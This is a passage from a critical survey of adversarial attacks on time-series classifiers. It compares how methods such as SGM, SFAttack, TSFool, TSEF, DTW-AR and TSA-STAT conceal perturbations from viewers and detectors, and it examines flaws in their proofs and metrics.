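A perturbation can stay within a small budget and still be obvious to anyone who looks at the plotted series. This matters more when someone is likely to check the plot. A cardiologist may check a heart recording before acting on the classifier's label, but nobody is likely to inspect a day of smart-meter readings. Several attacks try to hide the change from a viewer or an automatic detector, and their designers disagree about what makes a perturbation noticeable.

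### Why a plot shows what a picture hides

In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) drew the same two arrays of numbers as grey-scale images, which show each value as a shade, and as curves, which show it as a height. The values ranged from −1 to 1, and the arrays differed by 0.1 in a few places. These differences stood out more in the curves than in the images.

In *TSFool*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) changed a single value by about 38% in a photograph and in a heartbeat from the ECG200 dataset. The altered pixel is hard to find, but the altered heartbeat has an obvious spike. The comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because one value is over 1% of the heartbeat's 96 points but only 0.002% of the roughly 50,000 pixels in a photograph at the usual input size.

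A viewer seldom has the original series for comparison, so they usually notice an attack by a shape that the measured process wouldn't produce. In the z-normalised sine wave of 286 points from the MiniRocket example, neighbouring points never differ by more than 0.031. FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves every point up or down by exactly 0.1, so the perturbation jumps by 0.2 wherever the gradient changes sign, more than six times the largest natural step. The perturbation forms a square wave where the sign stays the same for several points at a time, and a sawtooth where it alternates from point to point. BIM and PGD also use the sign of the gradient for each step, and their projection leaves the perturbation at exactly ε or −ε for many points.

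In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) attacked a heart-rhythm classifier with PGD and found such square waves, which they judged physiologically implausible.

### The Smooth Gradient Method

The Smooth Gradient Method (SGM) makes jagged perturbations costly. It searches for the r that minimises

−μ·D(p, p′) + α·‖r‖₂ + λ·Σₜ |rₜ − rₜ₊₁|

The first term rewards a large KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after the change, the second penalises the size of the change, and the third penalises differences between the changes at neighbouring time steps. All three weights are 1 by default. Setting λ to 0 gives the plain Gradient Method (GM).

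To measure the result, the researchers who designed SGM use a score based on second differences, which show how sharply the series bends at each point:

s(x) = (1/(T − 1))·Σₜ (xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₊₁)²

A lower score means a smoother series, and a straight line scores 0. In their attack, Chen and colleagues use a third measure, the variance of the differences between neighbouring changes. The table shows all three measures for perturbations of six points.

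| Perturbation | SGM's penalty | Smoothness score | Variance of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at every point | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even slope from 0.1 to −0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Three points at 0.1, three at −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.0064 |
| 0.1 at the third point only | 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.0040 |
| Alternating 0.1 and −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.128 | 0.0384 |

SGM's penalty discourages the sawtooth but not the square wave, because it is the same for a sudden jump as for a gentle slope between the same two levels. The other two measures give different values for a jump and a slope. A perturbation with zero variance can be either constant or a steady slope, although Chen and colleagues write that it must be constant. On a heart recording, a steady slope would look like a drifting baseline.

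A lower SGM score doesn't guarantee a smaller limit on how abruptly the slope can change. The score adds up all the bends, while the limit depends on the sharpest one, so the proof SGM's designers also offer for this claim fails. For example, a series with one bend of 0.3 scores better than an equally long series with ten bends of 0.2. The score is still a sensible average, but a long series can score well despite a single conspicuous spike.

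The attack was tested on InceptionTime with all 128 UCR datasets. GM fooled the classifier on the most series, followed by BIM, SGM and Carlini-Wagner, and it succeeded more often than SGM on almost every dataset. SGM and BIM were about equally successful overall, but SGM made smaller changes on most datasets. SGM also had the best average rank for smoothness, and BIM had the worst. On Beef and Car, the number of successes fell as λ rose.

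Smoothing seems to lower the success rate more in the 2023 experiment by Dong and colleagues on the same datasets, where SGM's success rate was 12 points below GM's. A size penalty alone had already lowered GM's rate by seven points, so if their SGM included that penalty, as the original does, smoothing accounts for only about five of the 12. BIM was also well ahead of SGM in this experiment, which contradicts the earlier finding that the two were about equal.

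One plotted Beef spectrum shows that a larger perturbation can be harder to see. SGM's perturbation had the largest L2 norm, but the researchers saw no trace of it. BIM and GM left sawteeth that they could easily see, and Carlini-Wagner left faint ones even though it made the smallest change.

### SFAttack

The designers of SFAttack, Gu and colleagues, take nearly the opposite approach. They remove the slow part of the perturbation and keep the rapid oscillation. For each series, the attack works as follows:

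1. Find the segment that best distinguishes the series' class, known as a shapelet. To test a candidate, measure its distance from the closest-matching stretch of every series, split the dataset at a threshold distance, and calculate how much the split reduces uncertainty about the class.
2. Choose the wrong class that contains the most similar series, and compute the gradient of its probability.
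3. Separate the gradient inside the shapelet from the gradient outside it, scale each part to an L2 norm of 1, multiply the outside part by 0.1, and put the two together.
4. Decompose the result into cosine waves, delete the lowest-frequency quarter of them and convert the rest back into a series.
5. Rescale this to the L2 norm it had before the deletion and add a small multiple of it to the series.
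6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with a new gradient, for ten rounds in all.

The reduction in step 1 is the information gain,

E(D) − (|D₁|/|D|)·E(D₁) − (|D₂|/|D|)·E(D₂)

where E is the entropy of the class labels, and D₁ and D₂ are the two halves of the dataset D. With five series from each of two classes, a split that separates them perfectly gains one bit, and a split that leaves the classes evenly mixed gains nothing.

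In the experiments, the shapelet covers half of the series, so the attack is less local than it sounds. Before filtering, though, the other half receives only about 1% of the squared change. The filter in step 4 removes every wave longer than eight points, whatever the length of the series.

Anyone reimplementing SFAttack should follow the description rather than the formulas. As printed, the formula for step 2 picks the least similar series, and the algorithm then moves in the direction that lowers the chosen class's probability.

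It is also unclear why a white-box attacker would want a shapelet. A small perturbation of L2 norm ε confined to one segment can raise the loss by at most about ε times the norm of the gradient in that segment, so the attacker can calculate which half of the series is more sensitive. A shapelet search uses the data without using the network, so it may well pick a different half.

Gu and colleagues tested what each component contributes by removing it, using InceptionTime on a two-class ECG dataset:

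| Version | Success | L2 distance | DTW distance | Low-frequency part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SFAttack | 82.60% | 13.25 | 167.42 | 2.41 |
| Random segment instead of shapelet | 81.93% | 15.28 | 204.32 | 3.10 |
| No cosine filter | 82.46% | 14.67 | 186.47 | 5.39 |
| No similar-class loss | 80.18% | 13.40 | 169.89 | 2.42 |

A random segment worked almost as well as the shapelet, so the choice of segment mainly affected the distances. Removing the similar-class loss had the largest effect on success. A worse choice of target class can't explain this, because a two-class dataset has only one wrong class. The distances are doubtful because they are too large for the stated budget.

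If the distances are at least consistent with one another, they undermine the reason for the filter. Gu and colleagues describe FGSM's perturbations as mainly low-frequency square waves. On this dataset and network, however, the low-frequency part has a norm of 5.17, compared with 17.91 for the whole perturbation, so it accounts for only 8% of the squared change. Gu and colleagues also present a theorem that FGM produces less low-frequency change than FGSM at the same L2 norm, but in their results FGM's low-frequency part is larger in six of the nine combinations of dataset and classifier.

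### Smooth or jagged?

SGM's designers think the spikes and sawteeth left by attacks such as BIM attract attention, whereas Gu and colleagues object to FGSM's square waves, because they think shifts in level are easy to see and rapid oscillation looks like noise. A square wave has both features, since its flat stretches are low-frequency and the jumps between them are high-frequency.

Who is right probably depends on the series. On the sine wave above, a zigzag of ±0.1 would be obvious. In a z-normalised recording of pure noise, neighbouring points differ by more than 1 on average, and nobody would see the same zigzag. A slow drift of 0.1 would be hard to spot in either, unless the viewer knew where the baseline should be, as in the flat idle periods of an appliance's power record. If so, smooth perturbations should be harder to notice than jagged ones on smooth series, and the choice between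 them should matter little on noisy series.

Recording equipment can also limit the choice of perturbation. ECG devices typically filter out frequencies below 0.05 Hz, where the baseline wanders, and the hum of mains electricity at 50 or 60 Hz. Chen and colleagues therefore removed those bands while computing a perturbation for an attacker who injects a signal during the recording. They also optimised the perturbation over many possible starting times, and report 99.64% success in simulation. They lacked the equipment to test a physical attack.

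### What people noticed

The most direct evidence comes from Han and colleagues. Their target was a 13-layer convolutional network that classified single-lead ECGs as normal, atrial fibrillation, another rhythm or noise, with 88% accuracy on the three rhythm classes. Their attack searches for an underlying perturbation θ and smooths it before adding it:

x + (1/5)·Σᵢ θ ∗ Kᵢ

Each Kᵢ is a bell-shaped set of weights, 5 to 19 points wide, and the operation ∗ replaces every point of θ with a weighted average of its neighbours. PGD adjusts θ through this averaging, so it optimises the smooth perturbation directly. Smoothing a finished perturbation could stop it from working. The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly.

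Two clinicians then tried to tell the altered recordings from the originals in 100 pairs with PGD perturbations and 100 with smooth ones. On average, they picked out 95% of the PGD recordings but only 62% of the smooth ones, where guessing would give 50%. On the smooth pairs, the specialist in heart rhythms scored 65%. The other clinician scored 59%, which is within the range that guessing often produces on 100 pairs. In a separate test, they judged that an average of 246.5 out of 250 pairs still showed the same diagnosis.

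This is good evidence that smoothing hides an attack on an ECG. But averaging θ usually makes the perturbation smaller as well as smoother, so some of the drop from 95% to 62% may come from its smaller size. Chen and colleagues also showed their smooth attacks to ordinary people and cardiologists. Gu and colleagues rely on plots and numerical measures for high-frequency perturbations rather than tests with viewers.

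### Hiding among series of the same class

Wang and colleagues consider a different kind of concealment, in which the altered series still looks like a member of its original class. Their camouflage coefficient compares its distance from the average series of the original class i with its distance from the average series of the wrongly predicted class j:

C = (‖x + r − mᵢ‖/dᵢ) / (‖x + r − mⱼ‖/dⱼ)

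Here m is a class's average series and d is the typical distance of its members from that average. If an altered series lies 1.2 typical distances from the average of its original class and 2 from that of the wrong class, the coefficient is 1.2/2 = 0.6. If the coefficient is above 1, the series is relatively closer to the wrong class, and the classifier's "error" is no longer surprising.

The coefficient C can barely change even when the change to the series is obvious. Suppose a 96-point series is at distance 5 from its own class average and 8 from the other, and the two classes have equal typical distances, so C = 0.625. Adding a zigzag of ±0.1, which has an L2 norm of 0.98, may make a visible difference. But if the zigzag is perpendicular to the directions from the series to both averages, the distances become 5.10 and 8.06, and C rises only to about 0.63.

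The TSFool attack targets recurrent networks. It first builds a simple automaton that imitates the network's hidden states but groups inputs by their raw values. It then looks for a test series that the automaton labels correctly but the network misclassifies. Such a series looks typical of its class but already lies on the wrong side of the network's decision boundary. TSFool takes the nearest correctly classified series of the same class, moves it towards the misclassified one until it almost reaches the boundary, and adds a little random noise to push it across.

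TSFool therefore chooses which series to attack, while its competitors had to attack the whole test set. An extended version attacks every series, and Wang and colleagues also ran the other attacks on TSFool's chosen series. These are the averages over ten UCR datasets, with the success rate followed by the camouflage coefficient:

| Attack | All test series | Series chosen by TSFool |
|---|---|---|
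| FGSM | 72.1%, 1.08 | 83.9%, 0.90 |
| PGD | 76.8%, 0.99 | 81.0%, 0.87 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 69.9%, 0.94 | 81.2%, 0.90 |
| AutoAttack | 80.1%, 0.97 | 84.3%, 0.87 |
| TSFool | 83.9%, 0.78 | 87.8%, 0.81 |

AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's full set of attacks, which includes AutoPGD. In the headline comparison, TSFool scores 87.8% and AutoAttack 80.1%, but TSFool's lead is only 3.5 points on the same series. PGD's poor coefficient also improves considerably when it attacks the easier series.

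The first column may also understate how well the competing attacks did. On the two-class dataset ProximalPhalanxOutlineCorrect, the network's accuracy before the attack was 78.69%, and three of the competing attacks had exactly the same success rate. That would happen if they flipped every prediction, because flipping the network's wrong predictions corrects them. TSFool's extended version reached 80.41% there, so its success rate evidently wasn't limited to the network's original accuracy.

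Sixty-five volunteers helped test the coefficient on ECG200. In the first part, they saw seven TSFool series, each drawn once over the original class and once over the wrong class, and chose the better fit. The original class received 258 of the 455 votes and won in five of the seven cases. The wrong class received 164 votes, and 33 were neutral. In the second part, they compared TSFool's and PGD's versions of the same series over the original class. TSFool's version won all seven comparisons, with 396 votes to 45 in total.

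The volunteers judged how well a series fitted a group, not whether someone had tampered with it. The second part also compared perturbations of very different sizes. PGD's default ε was 0.3, and its perturbations averaged 22.7% of the data's range across the ten datasets, compared with 4.6% for TSFool. The votes support the coefficient as a measure of fit, but they don't establish whether smooth or jagged changes are easier to see.

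A better test would create smooth, high-frequency and unfiltered perturbations of the same series, all with the same L2 norm and all successful against the same network. People familiar with that kind of data would see one series at a time and say whether it had been altered. The test should include both smooth data, such as spectra, and noisy data, such as engine recordings, because the results may differ between them. It would need more than two clinicians, because reliably telling a 60% detection rate from a 65% one takes about 1,500 judgements per type of perturbation.

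### Can a detector find the change?

A program can check every series and detect patterns that people miss. In the noiseless sine wave, the smoothness score is about 0.0000002. A single jump of 0.2 raises it more than a thousandfold, so a simple threshold would catch FGSM. Real measurements contain noise, which makes detection harder.

SGM's designers trained a small FCN on each UCR dataset to separate original from perturbed series, using 80% of the series for training and the rest for testing. Half of the examples were perturbed, so guessing would score 50%. The detector reached almost 62% accuracy on BIM, the easiest of the five attacks to detect, and did worst on SGM. This order matches what people see, but the low accuracy is probably due more to the detector than to the attacks. Sokerin and colleagues cite an earlier detector that modelled normal series with measures from information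 theory and chaos theory, and identified FGSM and BIM perturbations with up to 97% accuracy on UCR datasets.

These balanced tests make detection look more useful than it would be where attacks are rare. Suppose one series in 1,000 is perturbed and a detector classifies 97% of both perturbed and clean series correctly. Only about 3% of its alarms would be real. With 62% accuracy on both, about 0.2% would be.

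Wang and colleagues tried four standard anomaly detectors, which learn what normal data look like instead of learning to recognise an attack. The detectors flagged 49% to 71% of PGD's series, but only 8% to 32% of TSFool's and 7% to 34% of Carlini-Wagner's. Three of the detectors had their lowest combined score for precision and recall on TSFool, and the fourth had its lowest on Carlini-Wagner. Both attacks make small changes, which may explain much of their advantage over PGD.

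### Attacks trained against a detector

An attacker who has the detector can use its gradients too. Sokerin and colleagues first train a discriminator, a network that outputs the probability D(x) that a series is perturbed. They start with strong perturbations, which are easy to recognise. As long as the discriminator's accuracy stays above 90%, they reduce the attack's step size by 20%, generate new examples and continue training. After eight reductions, a step of 0.03 shrinks to 0.005.

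They then freeze the discriminator and attack both networks at once by stepping along the sign of the gradient of

J(x, y) − α·log D(x)

The first term pushes the classifier towards a wrong label, the second pushes the discriminator towards "unperturbed", and α sets the balance between them. A variant replaces the sum with the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is small unless both are large. In the table, the effect on the classifier is again 1 minus its F1 score, and concealability is 1 minus the discriminator's F1 score.

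| Attack | Effect on classifier | Concealability |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 |
| SGM | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| Concealed, harmonic mean | 0.819 | 0.800 |
| Concealed, sum | 0.744 | 0.878 |

The harmonic version is only slightly less effective and much better concealed, and both versions beat SGM on both measures. But concealment was measured with the same discriminator that the attack trained against. On balanced data, a discriminator that guessed at random would have an F1 score of 0.5, giving a concealability of 0.5. A value of 0.878 means that the discriminator does far worse than guessing, so the attack has fooled it. A new detector trained on these concealed series might recognise them easily. The results therefore apply to cases where the attacker knows the defender's detector, and don't show whether the series would look normal to another detector or to a person.

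The method also worked poorly with SimBA, a black-box attack that tries random changes. Sokerin and colleagues suggest that such changes leave no pattern for the discriminator to learn.

### Fooling the explanation as well

Some systems pair a classifier with an explainer, which marks the parts of the series that mattered most for the label. A reviewer might then trust a label if the marked region looks sensible, without studying the curve. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* presents TSEF, an attack on this safeguard. TSEF makes the classifier output a chosen wrong label while the explainer still marks the region that supported the correct label.

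Ordinary PGD tends to be detectable here because it changes nearly every point, which scatters the explanation across the whole series. TSEF instead starts by learning a mask for the stretches whose removal would do most to produce the wrong label and preserve the explanation, with penalties that keep the mask small and connected. It then takes the Fourier transform of the masked stretches, multiplies each frequency component by a factor between 0 and 2, and scales the resulting change to fit the budget.

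The table compares the attacks on a transformer, with TIMEX++ as the explainer. TIMEX++ learns a mask of important points. Agreement measures how well the explanation ranks the reference region above the rest of the series, and a perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | PGD success | TSEF success | PGD agreement | TSEF agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar (simulated) | 84.6% | 84.8% | 0.258 | 0.845 |
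| PAM (physical activity) | 59.7% | 61.4% | 0.696 | 0.876 |
| Epilepsy (brain activity) | 19.1% | 19.9% | 0.658 | 0.912 |

On LowVar, TSEF produces the wrong label as often as PGD and keeps the explanation much closer to the original. On SeqComb-MV, another simulated dataset, removing TSEF's mask lowered its success from 78.9% to 49.1%, and removing its frequency filter lowered it to 67.8%.

The agreement score makes the Epilepsy result look stronger than it is, because four-fifths of the attacks failed to produce the target label. A failed attack may leave the explanation intact only because it changed little inside the model. Measuring agreement only among the successful attacks would be more informative.

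The budget was also large for an attack meant to escape notice. Each point could move by a tenth of the series' full range. On a z-normalised series running from −2 to 2, that is 0.4, four times the usual ε. A reviewer who checked the curve as well as the explanation might therefore still see the change. The attacker also needs the gradients of both the classifier and the explainer, so TSEF in this form can't target explainers that work by sampling or by repeatedly altering the input.

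## What if closeness is not measured point by point?

A norm compares an altered series with the original point by point. If a heartbeat arrives slightly late, many points differ even though the beat has the same shape. Some researchers have therefore replaced the norm with a measure that tolerates changes in timing or compares only overall statistics.

### A peak that moves by one step

Moving the peak of the five-point series x = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) one step to the right gives x′ = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The two series differ by 1 at two points, so their L2 distance is √2, or about 1.41. That is more than the L2 norm of x, which is 1.

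DTW may match one point with several, as long as the matches stay in order and the two ends line up. It finds the cheapest matching by filling in a table of running costs:

C(i, j) = (xᵢ − x′ⱼ)² + min{C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1)}

The DTW distance is the square root of the last entry, here C(5, 5). In the example, the first 0 of x matches the first two 0s of x′, the peaks match each other, and so do the remaining 0s. The two values in each matched pair are equal, so the DTW distance is zero.

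| Change to x | Altered series | L-infinity | L2 | DTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak moves one step | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Peak gets wider | (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Peak disappears | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second peak appears | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With an L2 budget of 1.2, the attacker can erase the peak but can't make the shift. With a DTW budget of 0.5, the attacker can make the shift or widen the peak, but can't make either of the other two changes.

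DTW also ignores how far the peak moves, so moving it two steps, to the fourth point, still gives a distance of 0. This is a problem if the timing determines the class, such as when the label records whether a household used an appliance in the morning or the evening. A warping window helps by limiting how far apart matched points can be. With a limit of one step, the two-step move has a DTW distance of 1.41. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) uses another replacement for the norm, the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form multiplies the amount that moves by how far it moves. Here it would be 1 for the one-step move and 2 for the two-step move.

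Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, prove that a DTW budget allows everything that an L2 budget of the same size allows, and more. Matching each point with its counterpart is one of the alignments DTW allows, so the DTW distance is never larger than the L2 distance. They count this as an advantage for the attacker, but it weakens their other argument, that L2 budgets let attackers change the true class, because any class-changing series within the L2 budget is also within the DTW budget. DTW protects the class better only if the budget is also smaller, like the 0.5 above.

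### An attack along a random matching

Computing DTW at every step of an attack is slow, because the table has T² entries and the best matching changes along with the series. Belkhouja and colleagues avoid this in their attack, DTW-AR, by picking one matching P at random and keeping it throughout. The total cost of any matching is at least as large as the cheapest one, so a small total along P guarantees a small DTW distance. The attack minimises

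max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, −5) + α₁·dist_P(x, x′) − α₂·dist_diag(x, x′)

The first part is a Carlini-Wagner margin that pushes the target class's logit 5 above the others. The second keeps the altered series close to the original along P. The third favours a larger point-by-point distance between the two series, to steer the attack towards series that an L2 attack would miss. Different random matchings can produce different adversarial examples for the same series.

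In white-box tests on five multivariate datasets, including Epilepsy and Heartbeat, DTW-AR made the classifier output the chosen label for every series and every target. Examples computed on a convolutional network also produced the target label on an LSTM 65% to 98% of the time and on a transformer 73% to 95%. On other datasets in the multivariate archive, some success rates were 50% or lower, in tests that included unseen networks and networks trained to resist other attacks. The norm-based attacks did no better in those cases.

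The attack gets its perfect white-box score without a fixed budget, because the algorithm doesn't take one as an input. The default weights, α₁ = α₂ = 0.5, also let some points move further with almost no added penalty. Suppose a point has the value 0 and P matches it only with a neighbour whose value is 1. If the attacker moves the point to v, the two distance terms add up to 0.5·|1 − v| − 0.5·|v|, which is −0.5 for every v from 1 upwards. Moving the point to 5 therefore gives the same sum as moving it to 1, although it adds 4 to the total along P. Some of these adversarial examples may be far from their originals even in DTW distance.

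An experiment with random warping suggests that ordinary variation in timing does little harm to accuracy. Networks trained on DTW-AR examples lost three to six percentage points of accuracy when the test series were randomly resampled in time. However, networks trained on the random warps classified only 20% to 52% of DTW-AR's examples correctly. Either DTW-AR finds unusually harmful changes in timing, or its examples also contain large changes in value. Reporting the examples' DTW distances would help to distinguish between these explanations.

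### Matching the statistics instead

TSA-STAT, the attack in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, requires each of several statistics S₁, S₂, … to stay close to its original value:

|Sᵢ(x′) − Sᵢ(x)| ≤ εᵢ

The statistics are the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either the skewness, which measures asymmetry, or the kurtosis, which measures how extreme the outliers are. The root mean square is redundant, because its square equals the squared mean plus the variance.

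The attack computes the altered series with a polynomial. At degree 2, this is

x′ₜ = aₜ + bₜ·xₜ + cₜ·xₜ²

with separate coefficients for every time step. Gradient descent adjusts the coefficients to minimise a Carlini-Wagner margin plus the total change in the statistics, with equal weights.

For a single series, additive perturbations can reach any adversarial example that a polynomial can, since any x′ equals x plus the perturbation x′ − x. Belkhouja and Doppa present a theorem to the contrary, but their proof compares polynomials with adding a fixed constant. A polynomial can help when the attacker applies one set of coefficients to many series, because the resulting perturbation depends on each series. In Belkhouja and Doppa's universal attacks on WISDM, a set of phone accelerometer recordings, polynomials of degree 1 and above worked better than degree 0, with little further gain from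 degree 3.

The 2022 experiments covered six univariate and three multivariate datasets. TSA-STAT produced the target label at least 70% of the time in most cases, but did worse on SyntheticControl and ChlorineConcentration, and on the latter it was only about as good as FGSM. Belkhouja and Doppa compared it with norm-based attacks mainly indirectly: they trained networks to resist FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner and found that TSA-STAT still fooled those networks. This shows that such training doesn't carry over to a different kind of change, but it doesn't show which attack is stronger.

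Accuracy on clean data gives better evidence for the approach. If adversarial examples no longer belong to their original class, training on them with the original label should lower the network's accuracy. But training on TSA-STAT's examples raised one network's accuracy on SyntheticControl from 90% to 97% and another's on ChlorineConcentration from 83% to 96%, while training on norm-based examples lowered accuracy on some datasets.

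Even so, the constraint is very loose, because none of these statistics depends on the order of the points. Sorting a heartbeat's values from lowest to highest would leave every statistic unchanged. TSA-STAT's gradient search may rarely produce such a series, but its definition of an adversarial example allows it.

The paper also offers a robustness guarantee. It adds Gaussian noise to a series thousands of times, counts the labels the classifier gives the noisy copies, and computes a bound δ from the frequencies of the two most common labels. It then states that the classifier will keep its label for any altered series whose mean differs from the original's by at most δ. This can't be right as stated, because all z-normalised series have a mean of 0 and the classifier would have to give them all the same label. The proof only covers the most common label over the noisy copies, and only when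 the same constant is added to every point of a channel, a change that z-normalisation would remove.

The bound also contains an error. The proof relies on the Rényi divergence of order α between two Gaussians with variance σ² whose means differ by μ. This divergence is αμ²/(2σ²), but the proof uses αμ²σ²/2. As a result, less noise gives a larger guarantee, and with one channel and a variance of 0.1, δ comes out ten times too large. The reported result that 28% of WISDM test series are certified up to δ = 1 is therefore unreliable.

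### A guarantee in DTW distance

Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) give a sounder guarantee in *Fortifying Time Series*, but it is for anomaly detectors, which only separate normal series from anomalous ones, and they leave classification to future work. Their detector adds Gaussian noise to 1,000 copies of a series and takes the median of their anomaly scores. Small changes to the series can move this median only by a limited amount, which gives an L2 radius r within which the decision holds with 99.9% confidence.

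To convert r into a DTW radius e, they use the fact that a warped series can take any value that the original takes within w steps, often at no cost. For each point, let Δᵢ be the largest change that stays within that range. With R = √(Σᵢ Δᵢ²) and M the largest Δᵢ,

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M if r > R, and otherwise e = 0

For the five-point series with w = 1, the first three points could each change by 1 and the last two could not change, so R = 1.73 and M = 1. An L2 radius of 2 gives a DTW radius of 0.41, but an L2 radius of 1.5 gives a DTW radius of zero. Smooth series get a larger DTW radius from the same L2 radius, because their values change little within a few steps.

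The conversion ensures that every series within DTW distance e is also within L2 distance r, so it protects no series that the L2 guarantee didn't already cover. Across eight datasets and three detectors, the average DTW radius ranged from 0.011 to 0.351, and the share of series with a radius above zero ranged from 11% to nearly 100%. The detector with the highest share had become useless, with an F1 score of 0.003.

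Liu and colleagues also ran a DTW-based attack with a budget of 1.0, well beyond those averages. On one dataset, the F1 score under attack was 0.948 for their defence, 0.761 for an L2-certified one and 0.084 with no defence. The certificate doesn't affect the detector's decisions, so it can't explain the lead over the L2 defence. A more likely cause is taking the median of the scores or removing some of the noise before scoring.

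### Editing the timing of a pen stroke

Online handwriting recognition works on the path of the pen, recorded as a sequence of coordinates. Adding noise to the coordinates makes the strokes visibly shaky. Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, instead delete and insert points. Their attack, AITE, repeats these steps until the label changes or it reaches a maximum number of rounds:

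1. Estimate how strongly each time step supports the correct class, using Grad-CAM. This method weights the channels of a convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class's logit and adds them up at each step.
2. Delete the time step with the most support, unless it is the first or last.
3. Find the two neighbouring points with the least support and insert a new point halfway between them.

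The length stays the same, but every point between the deletion and the insertion moves by one time step. The L2 distance can therefore be large even if the drawn character hardly changes. In some cases, one deletion and one insertion changed the label.

The table gives accuracy on handwritten digits. The attacker computed every adversarial example on a small convolutional network, then tried it once on each of three others. TI-MI-FGSM is a momentum attack that smooths the gradient along the time axis.

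| Attack | Attacked network | Deeper convolutional network | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| PGD | 12.4% | 74.2% | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.7% | 93.9% | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| TI-MI-FGSM | 67.5% | 71.2% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| AITE | 25.5% | 58.2% | 70.2% | 68.8% |

AITE is weaker than PGD against the network it was computed for, but transfers much better to other networks. On a dataset of 3,755 Chinese characters, it lowered a transformer's accuracy from 96.3% to 47.9%, while PGD lowered it only to 90.4%. However, PGD's budget was just 0.03 on coordinates running from −1 to 1, and no obvious number of edits corresponds to that budget.

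Choosing the points by Grad-CAM worked better than choosing them by the size of the input gradient, which left accuracy on the attacked network at 64.6%. But Grad-CAM tends to pick neighbouring points, and deleting several in a row can flatten a curve or cut off a corner. Its edits also produced characters less similar to the originals. On uppercase letters, AITE scored 0.81 on a standard index of image similarity, where identical images score 1, and PGD scored about 0.5. Tamura and colleagues have not yet tested whether people notice the edits or still read the same character. A comparison with random edits would also help show how much of the transfer comes from choosing the right points.

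### One measurement in many windows

When a system classifies a continuous signal through a sliding window, an attacker can't perturb each window separately, but a change that works in one may also work in the next. If a window of 200 measurements moves forward one measurement at a time, each measurement appears in up to 200 windows, and 16 successive windows share 185 measurements.

*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* examines such a system at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. A crystal collimator is a bent crystal that steers stray particles out of the beam and into an absorber, a process called channelling. Channelling works only at the right angle, so operators rotate the crystal while two monitors record particle losses. A convolutional network labels each window of this data as channelling, no channelling or "partial well", a weaker effect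 that operators don't want. Operators may have to repeat the scan if the network misses the channelling, or may stop too early if it reports channelling at a poor angle.

The study defines an adversarial sequence as a run of successive windows in which the attack changes every window's label. Each window keeps the altered measurements it shares with the previous one and adds one new measurement. A sequence is maximal if the attacker can't extend it by perturbing the next new measurement, and smooth if the class probabilities change only slightly from window to window. To prove that a sequence is maximal, one must show that no permitted value of the new measurement would extend it, which is generally very hard when the classifier is a neural network. The researchers therefore call a sequence maximal if a particular attack fails to extend it.

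To build one, they optimise a single perturbation of the whole recording to change as many labels as possible in a chosen range of windows, rather than extending one adversarial window step by step. Gradients pass back through each window's padding and z-normalisation to the shared measurements. Because both monitors respond to the same beam, the perturbation has a part common to both, limited to 0.10 standard deviations. It also has a separate part for each monitor, limited to 0.02.

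On the chosen recording, the perturbation changed the labels of windows 190 to 205 from channelling to partial well and left the rest of the scan much the same. The class probabilities also changed smoothly, so an operator would see no sudden jump. This is a single demonstration on a recording picked because it contained all three classes, so it can't show how often such sequences exist. Still, the result is not very surprising, because the network ends in global average pooling, which makes its output fairly insensitive to small shifts, and the 16 windows overlap.

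The study's tests on 296 separate windows show how misleading an unrealistic attack can be. When the researchers attacked the normalised, padded input directly, only 9.5% of the windows kept their label by the software's count, but the figure rose to 76.7% after they checked the changes in the raw signal. Under the attack designed for the full system, 79.4% kept their label. That attack should have found at least as many valid changes as the cruder one, so it was probably not the strongest possible, unless the check let through some changes that were too large. Training on adversarial examples raised the share from 79.4% to 86.2%, and from 39.2% to 57.8% with limits twice as large.

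### What a common yardstick is worth

These attacks come closer to changes that could happen to a real signal, but their results are hard to compare. DTW-AR balances distances with weights, TSA-STAT limits statistics, and AITE counts edits. Nobody knows which attack had more freedom, so we can't tell whether DTW-AR's 100% is more alarming than the roughly 70% to 75% of digits that AITE changed. The meaning of an L-infinity budget is unclear on many datasets, but two groups that use the same ε on the same normalised data at least allow the same changes.

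Failed attacks are also harder to interpret when closeness is not measured with a norm. PGD's projection step has no equally simple counterpart for a DTW budget or a set of permitted statistics, so an attack may fail only because its search was poor.

Researchers could recover much of the comparison by measuring every successful adversarial example in L-infinity, L2 and DTW distance, whatever budget the attack used. They could then plot the success rate against each distance and add PGD on the same network for reference. If timing matters in the data, they should compute DTW with a warping window and report its size.

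A norm-based attack can also be realistic. The collimator study bases its L-infinity limits on sensor noise, and standard PGD software can still run the attack. Another group could repeat it on a different network with the same limits.

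## How is attack success counted, and why do papers' figures disagree?

Two groups can attack the same network with the same norm and ε and still publish success rates ten points apart, because "success" has at least three meanings in this literature. Other groups report the drop in accuracy, either in percentage points or as a share of the original accuracy.

### One attack, six figures

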